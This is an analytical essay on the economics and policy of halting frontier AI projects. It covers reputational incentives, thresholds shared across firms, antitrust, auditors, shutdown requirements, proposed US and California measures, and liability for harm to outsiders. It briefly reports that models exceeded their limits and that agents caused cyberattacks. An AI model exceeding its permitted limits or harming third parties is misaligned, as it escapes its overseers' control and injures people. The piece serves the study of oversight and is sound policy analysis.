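California's current law on advanced AI, SB 53, relies heavily on disclosure. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and allows government bodies to check their claims. The aim is to help lawmakers avoid acting too late, or so early that they entrench bad rules. How well this works will depend on the checking, because a firm's own account of its safety is a weak favourable signal of the kind that can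 do harm.

### Why routine halts say less

If firms also halted work for ordinary reasons, such as scheduled inspections, a halt would be weaker evidence that something had gone wrong.

In the earlier example of Chulkov and Barron's setting, an executive who stopped a project had a 37.5% chance of being smart, and one who continued had a 58% chance. Suppose the firm also halts a random half of all projects for inspection, and outsiders can't tell why a given project halted. An executive whose project halts now has a 46% chance of being smart, so the gap between executives whose projects halt and those whose projects continue shrinks from 21 points to 12.

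In the 10-million project, the manager who receives 1% of the profit continued whenever the chance of success, *p*, was above 1/6. If the reputational harm from stopping shrinks in proportion to the gap, his threshold rises to about 0.24, roughly halfway between 1/6 and the firm's threshold of 1/3.

If every project halted for inspection, outsiders would learn nothing from a halt. They would instead look at which projects resumed, and an executive who chose not to resume would be as exposed as one who stops a project today. Routine halts therefore make it easier to pause and investigate, but not to abandon a model for good. They also make it harder for outsiders to notice a serious halt, so regulators should still receive the real reason for it in confidence.

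### Thresholds shared by several firms

A firm that stops alone may damage its reputation and lose customers to its rivals. A trigger that applied to every firm could prevent both losses.

In the earlier example, a firm that would bear 2 billion of the cost of an AI accident would accept a pause costing 300 million only if the chance of an accident was above 15%. Suppose 250 million of that is business that a similar rival would gain. If both firms pause, each loses only 50 million, so each prefers a joint pause when its own chance of an accident is above 2.5%.

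However, either firm would do even better if only the other paused. At a 5% chance of an accident, a joint pause costs each firm 50 million. A firm that continues while its rival pauses gains 250 million in business and loses an average of 100 million from accidents. It nets 150 million, which is 200 million better than keeping the agreement. If the chance of catching a violation is one half, the fine must exceed 400 million to deter it. A shared threshold therefore needs someone to check that firms comply and a large penalty for those that don't.

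On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The post argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). To pass each threshold, a firm would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The post also states that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that shared rules would keep cautious firms from falling behind.

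OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Anyone with the model and an agreed set of texts can calculate the score, which makes it hard to dispute. But perplexity measures ability, not danger. A firm could also get a more convenient score by using different texts, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI also suggests that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to what matters but harder to measure.

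As Constantin points out, the post doesn't say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a firm that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh for an opening proposal, but without a checker and a penalty, the agreement would be weakest where firms have the most to gain by breaking it.

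A threshold based on ability also wouldn't stop every firm at once, because the leading firm would reach it first and have to wait while others caught up. It would lose some of its lead, but its rivals couldn't overtake it by being less careful, since they would have to stop at the same threshold. Reaching the threshold first would probably impress investors, so a halt there should carry little stigma. By contrast, a rule that stopped every firm after a serious accident at one of them would work more like the industry-wide event in Grenadier and colleagues' model. The firm that had the accident wouldn't have to stop alone, and others could cite the halt as their reason for closing disappointing projects.

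Competition law is an obstacle to such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace of AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that the firms could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

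The subscribers' worry has some economic basis, because firms that agree to release fewer new models can charge more for existing ones, and a safety threshold gives them a respectable reason to agree. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A government could avoid much of the problem by setting the threshold itself, because the firms would then be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement with each other.

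### Current measures

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed an accord with the White House that contains some of these features. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each has agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

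These are deadlines for hiring people and holding meetings. The pledges are voluntary, and no date applies to the auditors' findings. The pledges don't require a firm to stop anything if it misses a deadline or its auditor finds a serious fault. The committee should have fewer reasons than the chief executive to continue a dangerous project, but it will review compliance with the firm's own standards.

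An auditor can make honest warnings much cheaper for a board to obtain if he is willing to report what he finds. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR telling California's senate that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI firms so that the firms will keep working with them.

In November 2026, an expert panel advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to firms, so that an auditor wouldn't lose future work by criticising a client. The panel also recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and requiring developers to show that they can shut a model down. State officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. These recommendations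 fit the models well, but they were not yet law, and legislators could not propose bills until 7 December.

Two of the panel's other proposals may achieve less than they seem to. The first would require firms to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. This helps when a firm knows what has happened, but OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that its models had exceeded their limits in the spring. The second would fund a public computing service with a surcharge on auditors' fees. The surcharge gives firms a reason to buy less auditing unless the law fixes how much they must buy.

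Three bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None had become law by early December. The table compares them with the accord and the California recommendations.

| Measure | Who would test models | How someone outside the firm could stop a model |
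|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditors that each firm hires | The dated pledges provide no way |
| California recommendations | Licensed auditors, perhaps assigned by the state | Emergency order if the firm refuses to act |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government could block it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government could refuse to approve its release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside firms | Commerce Secretary could block release or order an emergency halt |

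The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the first version was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards. Firms would have to allow outside review without knowing in advance what result would require them to halt development.

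The SAFE AI Act follows the models most closely. Its evaluators would test AI models before a firm used them internally as well as before release. A rule that covered only releases would miss a powerful model that the firm kept for its own researchers. The bill would also let a federal AI centre, CAISI, require firms to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. Firms would then have a shared threshold without having to negotiate one among themselves. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that firms would face civil penalties for violations.

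The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, an official might have to decide whether to halt a model without the evaluators and standards that should inform the decision. In Grenadier and colleagues' model of a plant closure, keeping authority with the board worked well because the board could learn from the manager's recommendation. An official who hears only from the firm and knows that it wants to continue for much longer is in a worse position.

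### Harm to people outside the firm

All the features of a halt rule could work perfectly and still leave firms continuing for too long. Take the 10-million project again, and suppose that finishing it also imposes an expected harm of 8 million on outsiders. For society, the value of finishing is now

30*p* − 10 − 8,

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.6. The firm's threshold is still 1/3. At *p* = 1/2, finishing gains the shareholders 5 million on average and costs outsiders 8 million, so a manager who serves his shareholders perfectly will finish a project that makes society 3 million worse off.

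Better governance inside the firm still helps. Suppose *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the manager's concern for his reputation has lowered his threshold to 1/6. Society's loss from projects that should have stopped then averages about 2.8 million per project. A halt rule that made him act exactly as shareholders wished would lower this to about 1.1 million, a reduction of roughly three fifths. No measure the firm took for its shareholders' sake would remove the rest.

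The gap can be even wider for AI, because some of the harm may come from models that work well. Suppose finishing does no harm if the project fails but 16 million of harm if it succeeds. Society's threshold rises to 10/14, or about 0.71. If success did more than 20 million of harm, the project would not be worth finishing for society even if success were certain, although investors would see only good news.

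Liability can make the firm take this harm into account. If it had to pay outsiders the full 8 million on average, its own threshold would be 0.6. If it expected to pay half, the threshold would be about 0.47. Under the SAFE AI Act, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Johnson reports that California has already sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

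But firms can't pay for damage that exceeds their assets. If the expected harm of 8 million is a 1% chance of causing 800 million in damage, and the firm has only 200 million, it expects to pay 2 million and its threshold is only 0.4. Requiring insurance would help with harms that insurers can estimate and cover, but it would do little about the worst accidents, which might leave no one to bring a claim or pay it.

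Liability can also discourage people from reporting problems. Suppose an incident has cost outsiders 8 million, and there is a 30% chance that they will trace it to the firm. Reporting it costs the firm 8 million, while silence costs 2.4 million on average. For reporting to cost less than silence, a court would have to award at least 26.7 million when a firm had concealed the incident. Reducing the firm's liability after a prompt report would also work, but the firm would then have less reason to prevent incidents.

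An outside authority could apply the threshold of 0.6 directly, without waiting for harm to occur. How much this achieves depends on what the authority has to prove. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would have let the government block a model if it posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (The Brussels Times, 2026). But the government would have had to show a court that the catastrophe was imminent, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

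If a delay costs 50 million and an accident would cost 1 billion, delaying is worthwhile when the chance of an accident is above 5%. It would be very hard to convince a judge that a 5% risk was imminent. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft bill could make stopping a dangerous release harder than it already is. Anthropic said it would revise part of the text.

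Career concerns can also affect regulators' decisions about halts. In the 1980s, Congress let insolvent savings banks stay open, often because they were in members' own districts. AI firms will be important employers and donors, so officials may be reluctant to halt their projects. An official may instead be too quick to order a halt if the public will blame her for an accident but never notice that she delayed a useful model.

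### Halting too often

Executives may order halts to look responsible. If the manager with 1% of the profit gains 0.05 million in future pay by stopping, he will stop unless

0.01 × (30*p* − 10) > 0.05,

which means unless *p* is above 1/2. Between 1/3 and 1/2, he is ending projects that shareholders would want him to finish. Whether this is bad for everyone else depends on the harm to outsiders. If that harm is 8 million, society wants him to stop whenever *p* is below 0.6, so his vanity is useful. If stopping earned him 0.1 million, he would continue only above 2/3, and would end some projects that both shareholders and outsiders would want finished.

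When a firm abandons a good model, people lose benefits such as the treatments for diseases and defence against cyberattacks that OpenAI's post mentions. A brief pause delays these benefits by a few weeks, so a firm can tolerate many more mistaken pauses than mistaken cancellations.

A high proportion of false alarms doesn't prove that a firm halts too often. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training runs are unsafe, and an alarm stops 90% of these along with 10% of the safe ones. Of the 140 halted runs, 95 are safe. If halting a safe run costs 5 million and an unsafe run would do 300 million of damage, the false alarms cost 475 million and the alarm prevents 13.5 billion of damage. But if an unsafe run would do only 10 million of damage, the alarm isn't worth having, because it prevents 450 million of damage, less than the false alarms cost.

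Frequent false alarms also make people less attentive. A reviewer who has seen two safe runs halted for every unsafe one may begin to dismiss alarms without checking them. Better tests would reduce both false alarms and missed unsafe runs, while making the rule stricter or looser only reduces one by increasing the other.

Halting too often is harder to detect than halting too rarely. An unsafe model may hurt people after its release and prompt journalists to investigate, but if a firm cancels a safe model, nobody finds out what it would have done. An AI firm can preserve some of the evidence by keeping a copy of each halted model in isolation, finishing the tests and recording whether the warning was correct. After a few dozen halts, the firm would have some basis for deciding whether its rule was too strict, although tests in isolation can't reveal everything a model would do in use.
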